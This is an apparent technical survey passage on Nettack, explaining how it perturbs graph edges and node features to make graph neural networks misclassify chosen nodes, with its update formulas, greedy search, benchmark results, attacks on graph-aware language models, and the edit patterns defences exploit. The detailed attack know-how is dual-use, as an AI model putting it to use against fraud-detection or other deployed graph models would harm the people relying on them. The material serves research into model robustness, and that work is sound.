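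and the surrogate loss is −0.417 − 0.340 − 0.167, or −0.924. The surrogate gives the wrong class a probability of 28 per cent. Neither b nor c has any influence yet, because no path leads from t to them.

### Updating Â² after an edge flip

To score a candidate edge, the attacker needs the target's row as it would be after the change. A simple formula for the entries shows why this doesn't require multiplying matrices again:

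[Â²][u, v] = Σ (1 / d̃ₖ) / √(d̃ᵤ · d̃ᵥ)

The sum runs over every node k that has an edge to both u and v, counting each node as having an edge to itself. For nodes t and a, k can be t or a, so the sum is 1/2 + 1/3, and dividing by √(2 · 3) gives 0.340.

Adding or deleting an edge between nodes m and n changes only the degrees of m and n and the edge itself. In the sum for any one entry, the only terms that can change are therefore those for u, v, m and n. All the other routes between u and v stay as they were, however many there are. Zügner and colleagues turn this into an update rule, Theorem 5.1 in their paper:

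[Â′²][u, v] = ( S₀ + S₁ + S₂ + S₃ ) / √(d̃′ᵤ · d̃′ᵥ), where

S₀ = √(d̃ᵤ · d̃ᵥ) · [Â²][u, v]

S₁ = − ã[u, v]/d̃ᵤ − a[u, v]/d̃ᵥ + ã′[u, v]/d̃′ᵤ + a′[u, v]/d̃′ᵥ

S₂ = − a[u, m]·a[m, v]/d̃ₘ + a′[u, m]·a′[m, v]/d̃′ₘ

S₃ = − a[u, n]·a[n, v]/d̃ₙ + a′[u, n]·a′[n, v]/d̃′ₙ

Here a[u, v] is an entry of the adjacency matrix, and ã[u, v] is the same entry after adding a self-loop to every node. A prime marks a value after the flip. The degrees d̃ₘ and d̃ₙ go up by one if the flip adds an edge and down by one if it deletes an edge. All other degrees stay the same.

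S₀ removes the old scaling from the old entry to recover the plain sum. S₁ replaces the terms for the direct connection between u and v, and S₂ and S₃ replace the terms for the routes through m and n. The final division applies the new scaling.

Adding the edge t–b changes the entry for t and a from 0.340 to 0.222. S₀ is √6 · 0.340, or 0.833. S₁ is −1/2 − 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3, or −0.167, because the new edge raises t's d̃ from 2 to 3. No route from t to a runs through b, so S₂ and S₃ are zero. The total is 0.667, and dividing it by √(3 · 3) gives the new entry. The neighbour a loses about a third of its influence on t, even though its own edges haven't changed.

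Updating one entry takes constant time, whatever the entry or graph. GreatX updates only the entries in the row that could change, which are those for the nodes within two steps of the target, the two ends of the flipped edge, and the neighbours of those ends. The degree test also updates in constant time, since a flip changes only two degrees.

### Scoring a change of features

Features are easier still. With the edges fixed, the surrogate loss is linear in X, so each word in each paper has its own separate effect:

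Υ[u, i] = [Â²][v₀, u] · ( W[i, c] − W[i, c_old] )

Adding word i to paper u changes the loss by Υ, and removing it changes the loss by −Υ. The value Υ is the influence of paper u on the target multiplied by how much more the word counts for the wrong class than for the old class. If that difference is 0.5 for some word, adding it to t in the five-node graph would raise the loss by 0.417 · 0.5 = 0.208. An influencer attack that added the same word to a would raise the loss by 0.170, and adding it to d would raise it by 0.083.

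For this calculation, Nettack fixes c as the wrong class that currently has the highest score. A new word could give a different wrong class the highest score. The true loss would then be higher than the calculated one, so the feature score can be too low but never too high.

Mafi and colleagues find a similar split when the attacker may change every node's features in a linear GCN by any amount. The best change is the product of one factor that depends only on the nodes' degrees and another that depends only on the weights.

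### The greedy loop

Edge scores and feature scores are both values of the surrogate loss after the change, so Nettack can compare them directly. In each round it makes whichever single change gives the highest loss:

```
train the linear surrogate on the clean graph and keep W
G = clean graph
while G differs from the clean graph by fewer than Δ changes:
    E = edge flips at attacker nodes that pass the degree test
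    e = the flip in E with the highest loss after the change
    F = feature flips at attacker nodes that pass the feature test
    f = the flip in F with the highest loss after the change
    if the loss after e is higher than the loss after f:
        flip edge e in G
    else:
        flip feature f in G
return G
```

This example is a direct attack on t in the five-node graph, with a budget of three edge changes and no test of whether the changes are hidden. The attacker can flip only the four possible edges at t. The table gives the surrogate loss after each possible flip at each step.

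| Edge | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t–a | delete: −1.000 | delete: +0.090 | restore: −0.333 |
| t–b | add: −0.333 | delete again: −0.924 | delete again: −1.000 |
| t–c | add: −0.333 | add: −0.070 | add: +0.333 |
| t–d | add: −1.000 | add: −0.555 | add: −0.333 |

At step 1, t–b and t–c tie, since b and c are in identical positions, and the attacker picks t–b. At step 2, deleting t–a is better than adding t–c. A second false edge would bring in more of c, but t would still be connected to a and, through a, to d. The deletion removes both at once and makes the loss positive, so the surrogate now misclassifies t. Adding t–c at step 3 strengthens the result. The target's row of Â² changes as follows:

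| Graph | t | a | d | b | c | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.417 | 0.340 | 0.167 | 0 | 0 | −0.924 |
| t–b added | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.136 | 0.222 | 0.136 | −0.333 |
| t–a then deleted | 0.417 | 0 | 0 | 0.340 | 0.167 | +0.090 |
| t–c then added | 0.333 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | +0.333 |

The probability of the wrong class rises from 28 per cent to 42, 52 and finally 58 per cent. With so few edges to choose from, we can check every combination of up to three flips, and none does better than this one.

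The value of a flip depends on the flips before it. Deleting t–a first would have lowered the loss from −0.924 to −1.000, because t would have had no neighbours left and only its own features would have decided the prediction. Once t has b as a neighbour, the same deletion raises the loss by 0.42. Nettack finds this deletion because it rescores all the candidates after each change.

Small coding details can undo this advantage. GreatX blocks deletions that would isolate a node, so it drops t–a from its candidates at step 1. In its documented code, later steps reuse the shortened list, so t–a stays off it even after t has a second neighbour. With the degree test switched off, GreatX would add t–b, t–c and t–d in turn and finish at −0.307, with t still correctly classified. The problem mainly affects targets with only one edge, but it is a reason to check which version of Nettack an experiment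 used.

### Running time

Zügner and colleagues give the running time as

O( Δ · |𝒜| · ( N · th + D ) )

where

- Δ is the budget, and so the number of rounds;
- |𝒜| is the number of attacker nodes;
- N is the number of nodes in the graph;
- th is the number of nodes within two steps of the target;
- D is the number of features.

In each round, every attacker node has at most N possible edges, each of which requires updating about th entries of the target's row. It also has at most D possible feature changes, each of which takes constant time. For the CiteSeer paper with three neighbours, N is 2,110, th is 13, D is 3,703 and Δ is five. A direct attack therefore takes roughly 5 · (2,110 · 13 + 3,703) steps, or about 156,000. An influencer attack through five nodes takes about five times as many, which is still little work for a computer.

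The value of th can grow during the attack, because each false edge brings the new neighbour's neighbours within two steps of the target. A target next to a highly connected node has a large th from the start. Zügner and colleagues found in experiments that the running time grew in proportion to the number of edge changes and the number of influencer nodes, as the formula implies. They scored the candidates one after another, but several processors could share the work because the scores within a round don't depend on each other.

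### Why exact scores beat gradients

Many attacks on neural networks rely on the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each input. This works well for images because the attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount, and the slope predicts the effect of such a small change well. An edge, however, is either absent (0) or present (1). To use a gradient, the attacker has to pretend that an edge can have a value in between, measure the slope at its current value, and assume that the slope stays the same all the way to the other value. In their conference slides, Zügner and colleagues sketch how far the loss predicted this way can be from the actual loss.

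The same thing happens in the five-node graph. The table compares the loss the slope predicts for each flip at step 1 with the exact loss. The slope also includes the effect of a partial edge on the degrees of the nodes at both ends.

| Flip at step 1 | Loss predicted from the slope | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|
| Add t–b | +0.389 | −0.333 |
| Delete t–a | −0.859 | −1.000 |
| Add t–d | −1.024 | −1.000 |

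Adding the edge t–b takes the attack only a little more than halfway to making the surrogate misclassify t, although the slope implies that this edge would be enough. For the deletion of t–a, the slope has the wrong sign. It implies that the loss would rise from −0.924, but the loss falls.

The slope is misleading because it changes as the edge's value goes from 0 to 1. For t–b, it falls from 1.31 at 0 to 0.20 at 1. The true effect of the flip is the average slope over this interval, which is 0.59. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (2022) plots such curves for several candidate edges and finds that the gradient at the starting point can be too high or too low. It corrects for this by modeling how the gradient varies between 0 and 1.

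Zügner and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2018, plotting the actual change in the loss against the change predicted by the gradient for several entries of the adjacency matrix. The values often differed, and in two of the plots they had opposite signs. *EvA* reports the same kind of sign error. *Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) proves more generally that flipping the edge with the largest gradient is not guaranteed to improve the attacker's objective. The gradient gives a good direction for a small step, but every flip is a step of the same fixed size.

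Wrong estimates do no harm if they still rank the flips correctly. In the five-node graph, the slope also ranks t–b and t–c first, so a gradient attack would begin with the same flip as Nettack. In the 2018 tests, a gradient-based attack came close to Nettack on the two citation graphs but did much worse on PolBlogs, so how much exact scores help appears to depend on the graph.

Gradients have the practical advantage of working for any differentiable model, whereas Nettack's exact scores rely on the simple form of the surrogate. But *EvA* points out that the gradient with respect to a sparse adjacency matrix isn't itself sparse, so a gradient attack that considers every possible edge needs memory proportional to the square of the number of nodes.

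Later papers, including one by Mafi and colleagues, sometimes list Nettack among the gradient-based attacks. This is accurate only for its feature changes. The loss changes linearly as a feature goes between 0 and 1, so the gradient gives the exact effect of the change unless a different wrong class becomes the highest-scoring one. For edge changes, Nettack calculates the new loss directly.

### What the simplifications cost

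The greedy loop isn't guaranteed to find the best set of changes, even for the surrogate, and it can fail when there are several wrong classes to aim for. Suppose the attacker can add two edges, and the target has no edges and scores 1 lower for each of two wrong classes than for its old class. Three other nodes, p, q and r, also have no edges. Compared with its score for the old class, node p's score is 1.1 higher for the first wrong class and 1 lower for the second. Nodes q and r each score 1 lower for the first wrong class and 1 higher for the second.

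Linking the target to p gives a loss of 0.05, while linking it to q or r gives 0, so the greedy attacker starts with p. But q and r move the target towards a different class from p, and adding either of them after p lowers the loss to −0.41. The best pair is q and r, which gives +0.24, but the greedy attacker doesn't find it because neither node is the best choice on its own. The loop also makes its second change even though every available edge lowers the loss, which turns a successful attack into a failed one. An attacker can avoid this failure by stopping as soon as the surrogate misclassifies the target, or by keeping the best graph found so far.

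*EvA* gives a more general reason to doubt scoring flips one at a time. Two flips that each lower the loss separately can raise it together, or the reverse. Scoring the candidates again after each change helps only if the first flip of a good pair scores well by itself. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust. Günnemann makes this point about attacks in general in *Graph Neural Networks* (2022), because they are heuristics and may have missed a harmful change. Showing that no allowed change can alter a prediction requires a mathematical proof, called a robustness certificate.

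Because Nettack keeps the weights fixed, it never looks for changes that work by disrupting training. This probably matters little for a single target. In the 2018 experiments, the model trained on the labels of about 211 CiteSeer papers, and a few edges around one target can affect the predictions for only a small number of them, so the weights should change little after retraining. Zügner and colleagues tested this by retraining a GCN on each changed graph, and direct attacks still made it misclassify almost every target. They concluded that the surrogate approximates the retrained model well enough.

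The two-layer surrogate only accounts for nodes within two steps of the target. In a three-layer victim model, nodes three steps away also influence the target's prediction, but their entries in the target's row of Â² are zero. The attacker could switch to Â³, as the formula of Mafi and colleagues allows, but each entry would then depend on paths through two intermediate nodes, and Theorem 5.1 would no longer apply. The target's row would also have fewer zeros. If the target has three edges and every other node has four, up to 40 nodes lie within three steps of the target, compared with up to 13 within two.

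Leaving out ReLU makes some changes look more useful than they are. Suppose a hidden value in a GCN is −2, which ReLU sets to zero. If the attacker adds a word that lowers the value to −3, the output is still zero, so the word has no effect through that part of the network. In the surrogate, the same word always shifts the scores by the same amount. Such errors may not matter much in practice. Mafi and colleagues designed their feature attack on a linear GCN, and after they put ReLU back, it was still the strongest of the comparable attacks they tried.

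## How well Nettack works, from the 2018 tests to the 2026 benchmark

Nettack chooses its changes using a simplified model, so its success depends on how often those changes also fool a different model. In 2018, Zügner and colleagues found that direct attacks on a GCN almost always succeeded. In a much larger benchmark from 2026, with at most five changed edges per target, the same attack fooled a GCN about 60 per cent of the time on citation graphs but rarely on two graphs of web pages.

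### The 2018 experiments

Zügner and colleagues ran their tests on five random splits of each graph. For each split, they trained the surrogate and picked 40 targets from the test nodes it classified correctly. Ten had the highest classification margins, ten had the lowest, and the other 20 were chosen at random. They attacked each target separately, with a budget of changes equal to the target's degree plus two. They then retrained the victim model on the changed graph and checked whether it still classified the target correctly.

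The 2018 tests compared Nettack with two simpler direct attacks, one that follows the gradient and one that adds edges between the target and random nodes of other classes. Besides the GCN, the attacks were tested on Column Networks and DeepWalk, which work differently from the surrogate. Column Networks is another graph model that learns from labelled nodes. DeepWalk ignores features and uses only the edges to give each node a list of numbers. A simple classifier then predicts the node's class from those numbers.

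The table shows the percentage of targets that each victim still classified correctly.

| Graph | Victim | No attack | Nettack, direct | Gradient | Random edges | Nettack, influencer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | GCN | 90 | 1 | 3 | 61 | 67 |
| Cora-ML | Column Networks | 84 | 17 | 18 | 52 | 68 |
| Cora-ML | DeepWalk | 82 | 2 | 10 | 46 | 59 |
| CiteSeer | GCN | 88 | 2 | 7 | 60 | 62 |
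| CiteSeer | Column Networks | 76 | 20 | 23 | 52 | 54 |
| CiteSeer | DeepWalk | 71 | 1 | 5 | 38 | 48 |
| PolBlogs | GCN | 93 | 6 | 41 | 36 | 86 |
| PolBlogs | Column Networks | 92 | 47 | 55 | 56 | 62 |
| PolBlogs | DeepWalk | 63 | 6 | 37 | 30 | 91 |

Without an attack, the GCN got only 90 per cent of the Cora-ML targets right, because the targets were nodes that the surrogate, not the GCN, had classified correctly. About ten points of every failure rate in that row are therefore not due to the attack. The influencer attack left 67 per cent correct, a drop of 23 points.

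The direct attack fooled DeepWalk almost as often as it fooled the GCN, even though DeepWalk has no convolution layers and doesn't use the surrogate's features. This suggests that the attack doesn't just exploit a quirk of one architecture, which is expected when the budget is large enough to replace all of a target's edges. The attack worked less well on Column Networks, especially on PolBlogs, where they still classified nearly half the targets correctly.

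PolBlogs also produced some odd results. Random edges did more damage to the GCN than the gradient attack did, and DeepWalk was right 91 per cent of the time after an influencer attack, compared with 63 per cent on the clean graph. Influencer attacks were weaker than direct ones in every case, and they required the attacker to see much more of the graph.

Zügner and colleagues also grouped the targets by degree. After a direct attack, the victim model still correctly classified 0.3 per cent of targets with one to five edges, 1.4 per cent of those with 11 to 20, and 5 per cent of those with more than 100. The researchers concluded that high-degree nodes are slightly harder to attack. But the budget grew with the degree, so a node with 100 edges received 102 changes, and the test could not show how such a node would fare against only a few changes.

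### The design of the 2026 benchmark

In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) tried to compare attacks under equal conditions. They complain that earlier papers often used a single data split, victim models with untuned settings, or targets that were easy to attack. They also criticise the 2018 tests for being published without standard deviations or data splits.

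Their study took 453,461 training runs, 354,501 of them to tune the models. For the GCN, they tried 2,187 combinations of settings, such as the number of layers and the learning rate, and kept the most accurate one on a validation set from the clean graph. They tuned the surrogates the same way. Most results are averages over five splits with three runs each, and the training set holds 10 per cent of the nodes, as in 2018.

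The undefended victims are a GCN and three other graph networks, GraphSAGE, GIN and PNA, which combine information from neighbours in different ways. The graphs are:

- Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, three homophilic citation networks;
- Chameleon and Squirrel, two heterophilic networks of Wikipedia pages;
- OGB-arXiv, a citation network of 169,343 computer science papers.

Ngo and colleagues tested Nettack, five other published attacks and a simple baseline of their own, L1D-RND. The other published attacks are FGA and PGD, which follow gradients; SGA, the faster attack by Li and colleagues; GOttack, which scores fewer candidate edges than Nettack; and PR-BCD, which is designed for large graphs.

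Each run used 50 targets that the victim model classified correctly: the ten with the highest degree, the ten with the lowest degree, the ten with the highest margin, the ten with the lowest margin, and ten chosen at random. The attacker could change between one and five edges, regardless of the target's degree. The main tests did not change node features.

### Results on undefended models

The next table gives the percentage of targets that a GCN misclassified after retraining on the changed graph. Here a higher number means a stronger attack.

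| Attack | Cora, 1 edge | Cora, 5 edges | PubMed, 1 edge | PubMed, 5 edges | Squirrel, 1 edge | Squirrel, 5 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 33.5 | 63.1 | 34.1 | 58.4 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| GOttack | 33.3 | 63.2 | 35.6 | 59.2 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| FGA | 30.0 | 65.1 | 35.3 | 58.0 | 63.9 | 72.4 |
| PGD | 31.7 | 58.5 | 33.6 | 45.5 | 52.3 | 65.7 |
| SGA | 29.3 | 63.7 | 34.1 | 54.4 | 53.5 | 66.4 |
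| PR-BCD | 32.8 | 63.7 | 29.6 | 54.4 | 70.3 | 74.3 |
| L1D-RND | 15.5 | 34.7 | 9.7 | 23.2 | 34.7 | 71.5 |

Across the three homophilic graphs and all four victim models, Nettack had the best average rank, 1.64 out of seven, and FGA came second with 3.10. These ranks exaggerate the difference on the GCN, where five of the published attacks were within two points of each other on Cora with a budget of five edges. In evasion tests on Cora and CiteSeer, PR-BCD beat Nettack on the GCN at every budget.

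Nettack's lead comes mostly from the other three victims. With five edges on Cora, it made PNA misclassify 74.9 per cent of targets after retraining, compared with 59.3 per cent for PR-BCD. On GraphSAGE the figures were 70.9 and 61.5 per cent. So an attacker who doesn't know what kind of graph network a bank uses would have good reason to choose Nettack, at least on a homophilic graph. GraphSAGE was still the most resistant victim when Ngo and colleagues averaged over all three graphs and all five budgets. After retraining, Nettack fooled it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 53 to 57 per cent for the other victims.

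Nettack barely worked on the heterophilic graphs. Ngo and colleagues describe it as the second-worst attack there, with an average rank of 5.48, but in their detailed tables it ranks last for every victim model on both graphs when results are averaged over the five budgets. On Chameleon, it made the retrained GCN misclassify only about 8 per cent of targets, and extra edges barely raised that share.

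It is not clear why Nettack did badly on Squirrel. The graph is dense, with more than 80 edges per node by the benchmark's counts, which could weaken an attack limited to five changes. But density can't be the whole explanation, because PR-BCD fooled the GCN on 70 per cent of targets with a single edge. Nor can the linear surrogate, because SGA also uses one and reached 66 per cent. GOttack, which scores edges much as Nettack does, also did badly. The result matters for fraud detection, where the graphs are often heterophilic, because a bank that tested its model only with Nettack could be far too confident in it.

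In the benchmark, Ngo and colleagues also found poisoning easier than evasion on homophilic graphs, although Zügner and colleagues had considered it harder. With one changed edge, Nettack's average success rate was 32.5 per cent in poisoning and 27.8 per cent in evasion. Part of this difference may come from retraining itself, because a retrained model can misclassify a low-margin node even on a clean graph. This happened to about 10 per cent of the Cora-ML targets in the 2018 tests, and the benchmark does not subtract such mistakes.

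### Large graphs and running time

Only SGA, PR-BCD and L1D-RND completed the tests on OGB-arXiv within the 120-hour limit. FGA and PGD, which consider every possible edge, ran out of memory, and Nettack was too slow.

On Cora, Nettack took about 20 seconds to attack 50 targets, changing one edge for each, and on PubMed it took about seven minutes. That is 21 times as long on a graph with seven times as many nodes, which fits the running-time formula if the targets' two-step neighbourhoods are also larger. On OGB-arXiv, the benchmark's timings come to about 21 minutes to change one edge for one target, or more than 17 hours for all 50. SGA took about half a second per target.

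Ngo and colleagues point out that even OGB-arXiv is small by industry standards. An attacker with one target could wait 21 minutes, so Nettack's slowness wouldn't protect a particular account. But a bank auditing a large network would want to check thousands of accounts, and Nettack's slowness makes that impractical.

### How much the target's degree matters

With a fixed budget, degree has a much larger effect than the 2018 results suggested. Ngo and colleagues averaged the misclassification rates for Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD over the four undefended victims, this time without retraining:

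| Edges at the target | Cora, % misclassified | CiteSeer, % misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 84 |
| 3 | 79 | 71 |
| 5 | 61 | 47 |
| 7 | 50 | 31 |
| 10 | 31 | 35 |
| 12 | 47 | 19 |
| 14 | 6 | 0 |

The decline isn't smooth, and the rates for well-connected nodes vary widely, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points for Cora nodes with 12 edges. Still, in the poisoning tests on homophilic graphs, the attacks succeeded on only 5 to 28 per cent of the high-degree targets, even though the victim models had no defence.

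The same pattern holds when attacks change features instead of edges. Feature attacks made the victim models misclassify 94.9 per cent of low-degree targets and 11.9 per cent of high-degree ones. Nettack was again the strongest overall, with an average rank of 1.52.

Ngo and colleagues conclude that earlier tests overstated the danger, because nodes in many real networks have far more connections than a typical paper in Cora. They suggest that defenders focus on protecting nodes with few connections. That would suit fraud detection, since a new account has few connections and is a natural choice for a criminal.

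### Why the success rates fell after 2018

In the 2018 tests, the GCN misclassified 99 per cent of Cora-ML targets after a direct attack. In the 2026 benchmark, it misclassified 63 per cent of Cora targets after the strongest attack within the budget. Ngo and colleagues emphasise the choice of targets and the tuning of the victim model as reasons why results differ between studies.

To measure the first, they repeated their tests without using degree to choose targets. Including the degree-based groups lowered success rates by 9.8 points on average, and by 15 points on PubMed. The effect on Nettack was smaller in the case closest to the 2018 test, a GCN retrained on Cora, where it was 4.2 points with five edges. This may be partly because the degree-based groups include both the ten highest-degree nodes and the ten lowest, which are very easy to attack.

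Tuning the victim models changed attack success rates by 5.2 points on average, with extremes of −16 and +19. Tuned victims were generally easier to fool on Cora and CiteSeer. On PubMed, tuning made GraphSAGE harder to fool, and it cut Nettack's success rate by 18 points in evasion tests with five edges. But in evasion tests of Nettack against a GCN on Cora, tuning changed the success rate by at most about three points.

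Target choice and tuning therefore explain only a small part of the drop from 99 to 63 per cent. The rest probably comes mainly from the attacker's smaller budget. In 2018, the attacker could make 16 changes when the target was a paper with 14 citations, whereas in 2026 the limit was five. The 2018 attack could also change words in the target paper, and it was tested on the Cora-ML graph rather than Cora.

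The two results are compatible because they assume different attack budgets. An attacker who can replace all of a node's connections nearly always succeeds against a GCN on a citation graph. An attacker who can change only five usually succeeds if the node has few connections and usually fails if it has many. Changing five connections is closer to what most people would call a small change.

### A baseline with almost no optimisation

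Ngo and colleagues designed L1D-RND to check how much the sophisticated attacks gain from their sophistication. It needs no surrogate, gradients or labels. For each change, the attacker tosses a coin to decide whether to add or delete an edge:

- To add one, the attacker takes a random sample of nodes that aren't connected to the target, and links the target to whichever has the most edges.
- To delete one, the attacker takes a random sample of the target's original neighbours. For each, the attacker adds up all the feature values of that neighbour and the nodes around it, and then cuts the edge to the neighbour with the highest total.

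Attacking 50 Cora targets this way took less than a second. L1D-RND was the weakest attack overall on the homophilic graphs, so Nettack's search clearly helps there. With five edges against a GCN on Cora, the baseline fooled the model on 35 per cent of targets, and Nettack's search added 28 points. A reader who saw only the 35 per cent might credit it to clever optimisation. Against PNA, L1D-RND beat every published attack on all three homophilic graphs in evasion tests with one changed edge.

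On Squirrel, L1D-RND did far better than Nettack, making the GCN misclassify 71 per cent of targets with five edges. On OGB-arXiv, it beat PR-BCD in eight of ten comparisons on GraphSAGE, and it was often among the strongest attacks against defended models.

Although L1D-RND relies partly on chance, its choice of nodes matters. It did better than purely random changes in 84 per cent of settings, and a version that only added edges often did better still. Ngo and colleagues think that linking a target to a highly connected node distorts the prediction for the target because that node brings in information from so many others. They also suspect that some defences work against the patterns that optimised attacks produce but miss simpler ones.

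### Graph models that use language models

Since 2025, several groups have attacked graph models that use a language model to process the text attached to each node. In the simplest design, the language model only turns each text into a list of numbers, which replaces the word counts as input to an ordinary graph neural network.

Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, tested 24 such combinations with Nettack and two other single-target attacks. All the targets had more than ten edges, and the attacker changed one to five edges. The table shows the percentage of targets that a GCN classified correctly after the stronger version of Nettack, first with traditional text features and then with the best features from a language model.

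| Graph | Traditional features | Best language-model features |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 58.2 | 67.6 |
| PubMed | 70.9 | 84.8 |
| Amazon products | 75.1 | 85.8 |
| Recent arXiv papers | 56.4 | 67.5 |

On Cora and PubMed, the improvement is almost entirely a gain in robustness. The reported drops imply that the two versions were about equally accurate on these targets before the attack, at around 85 per cent on Cora and 90 per cent on PubMed. On the arXiv papers, the language-model version was already about nine points ahead on the clean graph, so most of its advantage there comes from better classification. Ma and colleagues included the arXiv graph because its papers date from 2023 or later and the language models were therefore unlikely to have seen them in training.

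Better text features did not always help. With features from one of OpenAI's embedding models, a graph attention network classified 52.1 per cent of the Cora targets correctly after the attack, compared with 54.0 per cent with traditional features.

Other designs let the language model make the prediction itself. LLaGA arranges a node's neighbours in a fixed-length sequence, which a small trained network, the projector, converts into input for a language model. Olatunji, Boenisch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)*, found that LLaGA's robustness depended heavily on when the attack took place. On Cora, Nettack lowered LLaGA's accuracy from 0.89 to 0.55 when the attack came after training (evasion), but only to 0.87 when they retrained the projector on the changed graph.

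These figures are not comparable with the success rates above because they measure overall accuracy, not how often an attack on a chosen node succeeds. Olatunji and colleagues ran Nettack on one node after another and combined the results, changing 10 per cent of all edges. *TrustGLM* (2025) also reports that LLaGA is fragile, with a 43 per cent drop in accuracy on Cora under Nettack, the largest among the models the paper covers.

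When Olatunji and colleagues tested Nettack in evasion on PubMed, GraphPrompter fell from 0.90 to 0.81 and LLaGA from 0.90 to 0.84. They consider GraphPrompter more robust than LLaGA because it combines a graph network with the node's own text, which changes to the edges leave intact, but these results don't support that for Nettack.

The most recent test covers zero-shot models, which learn from some graphs and then classify nodes in a new one without further training. In *ZeroGAR*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked 13 of them with SGA, chosen because some of the graphs were large. The budget was one to five edges per target on Cora and CiteSeer, and 10 to 30 on the densest graphs. Models that predict with a graph network lost 18.4 per cent of their accuracy on average. Models that describe the graph in words to a language model lost 3.1 per cent, and those that convert it into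 special input tokens, as LLaGA does, lost 2.5 per cent.

Some of this apparent robustness means little, because a model with accuracy near chance has little to lose. Without any training on Cora, LLaGA classified only 14.8 per cent of the dataset's nodes correctly, about the rate expected from random guesses among seven classes. Small losses are more convincing for the much more accurate models in the test, such as Llama 3.1, which reads a description of the graph and scored 65.7 per cent on clean Cora. But relying on text makes models vulnerable to changes in that text. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the text of some nodes, both kinds of language-model predictor lost more than 20 per cent of their accuracy, while the graph-network models lost 8.3 per cent.

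## Which edits the attack picks, and the defences built on that

With five edges on Cora, Nettack fools a GCN on 28 percentage points more targets than near-random changes do, so its edits must differ systematically from random ones. Researchers have looked for these differences to design faster attacks and to help defenders filter out malicious edits. They found clear patterns, and defences that use them work well against Nettack, but attackers who know about such a defence can usually get round it by choosing other edits.

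### Added edges between unlike nodes

Attacks on graphs add edges more often than they delete them. One likely reason is that there are far more edges to add than to delete. For a CiteSeer paper with four citations, a direct attacker can delete any of four edges or add any of 2,105, so the most damaging edit is usually an addition.

Jin and colleagues counted the edits made by Metattack, the global attack from 2019. When it could change 5 per cent of Cora's edges, it added 226 edges and deleted 27. At 25 per cent it added 981 and deleted 287, so deletions made up a larger share. On PolBlogs the split at 25 per cent was much more even, with 2,500 additions and 1,678 deletions.

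Most of the added edges connected nodes with different labels and very dissimilar features, while most of the deleted edges had connected nodes with the same label and similar features.

On a homophilic graph, Nettack's surrogate loss favours the same choices. In a citation graph, for example, linking the target to a paper whose words point strongly to another topic pulls the target's prediction towards that topic, and such a paper tends to share few words with the target. On a heterophilic graph, linked nodes often belong to different classes, so a difference in class doesn't make an edge suspicious.

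Zügner, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, studied Nettack's own choices. Their article is an extended journal version of the 2018 paper. As Günnemann describes the analysis, they let Nettack change only the target's edges, and then compared the nodes at the other end of those edges with all the nodes in the graph. The two groups differed significantly:

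- Nettack tended to link the target to nodes with few edges, and to cut its links to nodes with many.
- The new neighbours tended to lie at the periphery of the graph. They had few nodes within two steps, and their paths to other nodes were long.
- The new neighbours' features were unlike the target's.

The first two findings overlap, because a node with few edges usually has few nodes within two steps.

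Zügner, Borchert and colleagues used the patterns to design a faster attack, Fasttack. Jin and colleagues describe it as ranking the possible edits by their impact and making the top ones. According to Günnemann, Zügner's team also trained a model to predict an edit's impact from properties such as degree and feature similarity, and applied it to graphs it had not seen. An attacker who uses such predictions needs to know the graph but not the victim model. The predicted edits were often effective, so the patterns carry over from one graph to another. But the edits did less damage than Nettack's, so the patterns don't capture everything Nettack gains by scoring each edge exactly.

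### Why low-degree neighbours have more influence

Hussain, Duricic and colleagues (2021), in *Structack*, explained the preference for low-degree nodes by the way a GCN normalises the adjacency matrix. Like Nettack's surrogate, their simplified model leaves out ReLU. After K layers, the features of node w then enter the prediction for node u with the weight

( 1 / √(dᵤ · d_w) ) · Σ 1 / ( d₁ · d₂ · … · d₍K₋₁₎ )

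The sum runs over every path of K steps from u to w, and d₁, d₂ and so on are the degrees of the nodes in between. Each degree includes the node's edge to itself. With two layers, this is the formula for the entries of Â² that Nettack updates after each flip.

The degree of w appears under the square root, as it does in Â itself. In a two-layer model, having few edges gives a new neighbour an even greater advantage, because the sum also contains the term 1/d_w. For example, if a target with three edges gains a fourth, the new neighbour gets a weight of 0.14 if it had one edge before the attack, and 0.04 if it had eight.

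This calculation covers only the new neighbour's own features. The edge also brings that node's other neighbours within two steps of the target. If each of them has three edges, the low-degree node's one other neighbour contributes 0.07, and the high-degree node's eight contribute 0.18 in total. With the new neighbour's own contribution included, the totals are almost equal, at 0.21 for the low-degree node and 0.22 for the high-degree node.

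A low-degree neighbour therefore brings in about as much outside information as a high-degree one, but from fewer nodes. This probably suits Nettack, which can search the whole graph for one or two nodes that point strongly to the wrong class, whereas a group of nine is more likely to include weak or conflicting evidence. The similar amounts may also explain how L1D-RND, the simple baseline in the 2026 benchmark, can succeed by linking targets to highly connected nodes.

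Hussain and colleagues tested their argument on five graphs. They sorted the nodes into ten equal groups by degree, added random edges between two groups at a time, and trained a GCN on each changed graph. Each time, they increased the number of edges by 5 per cent. Accuracy fell most when both ends of the new edges had low degree. In a second test, edges between distant nodes did more harm than edges between nearby ones.

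The degree test doesn't fully isolate the influence of a low-degree neighbour. Overall accuracy includes the nodes at both ends of each new edge, and nodes with few edges are also the easiest to get misclassified, so part of the effect may come from adding edges to vulnerable nodes.

*DeepInsight* (Zhu, Shan and colleagues, 2021) expanded Nettack's score in a similar way and found that the attack also tends to pick nodes that share neighbours with the target. Each shared neighbour adds a path and so increases the node's weight. In the earlier five-node example, the shared neighbour b supplies a third of c's final weight.

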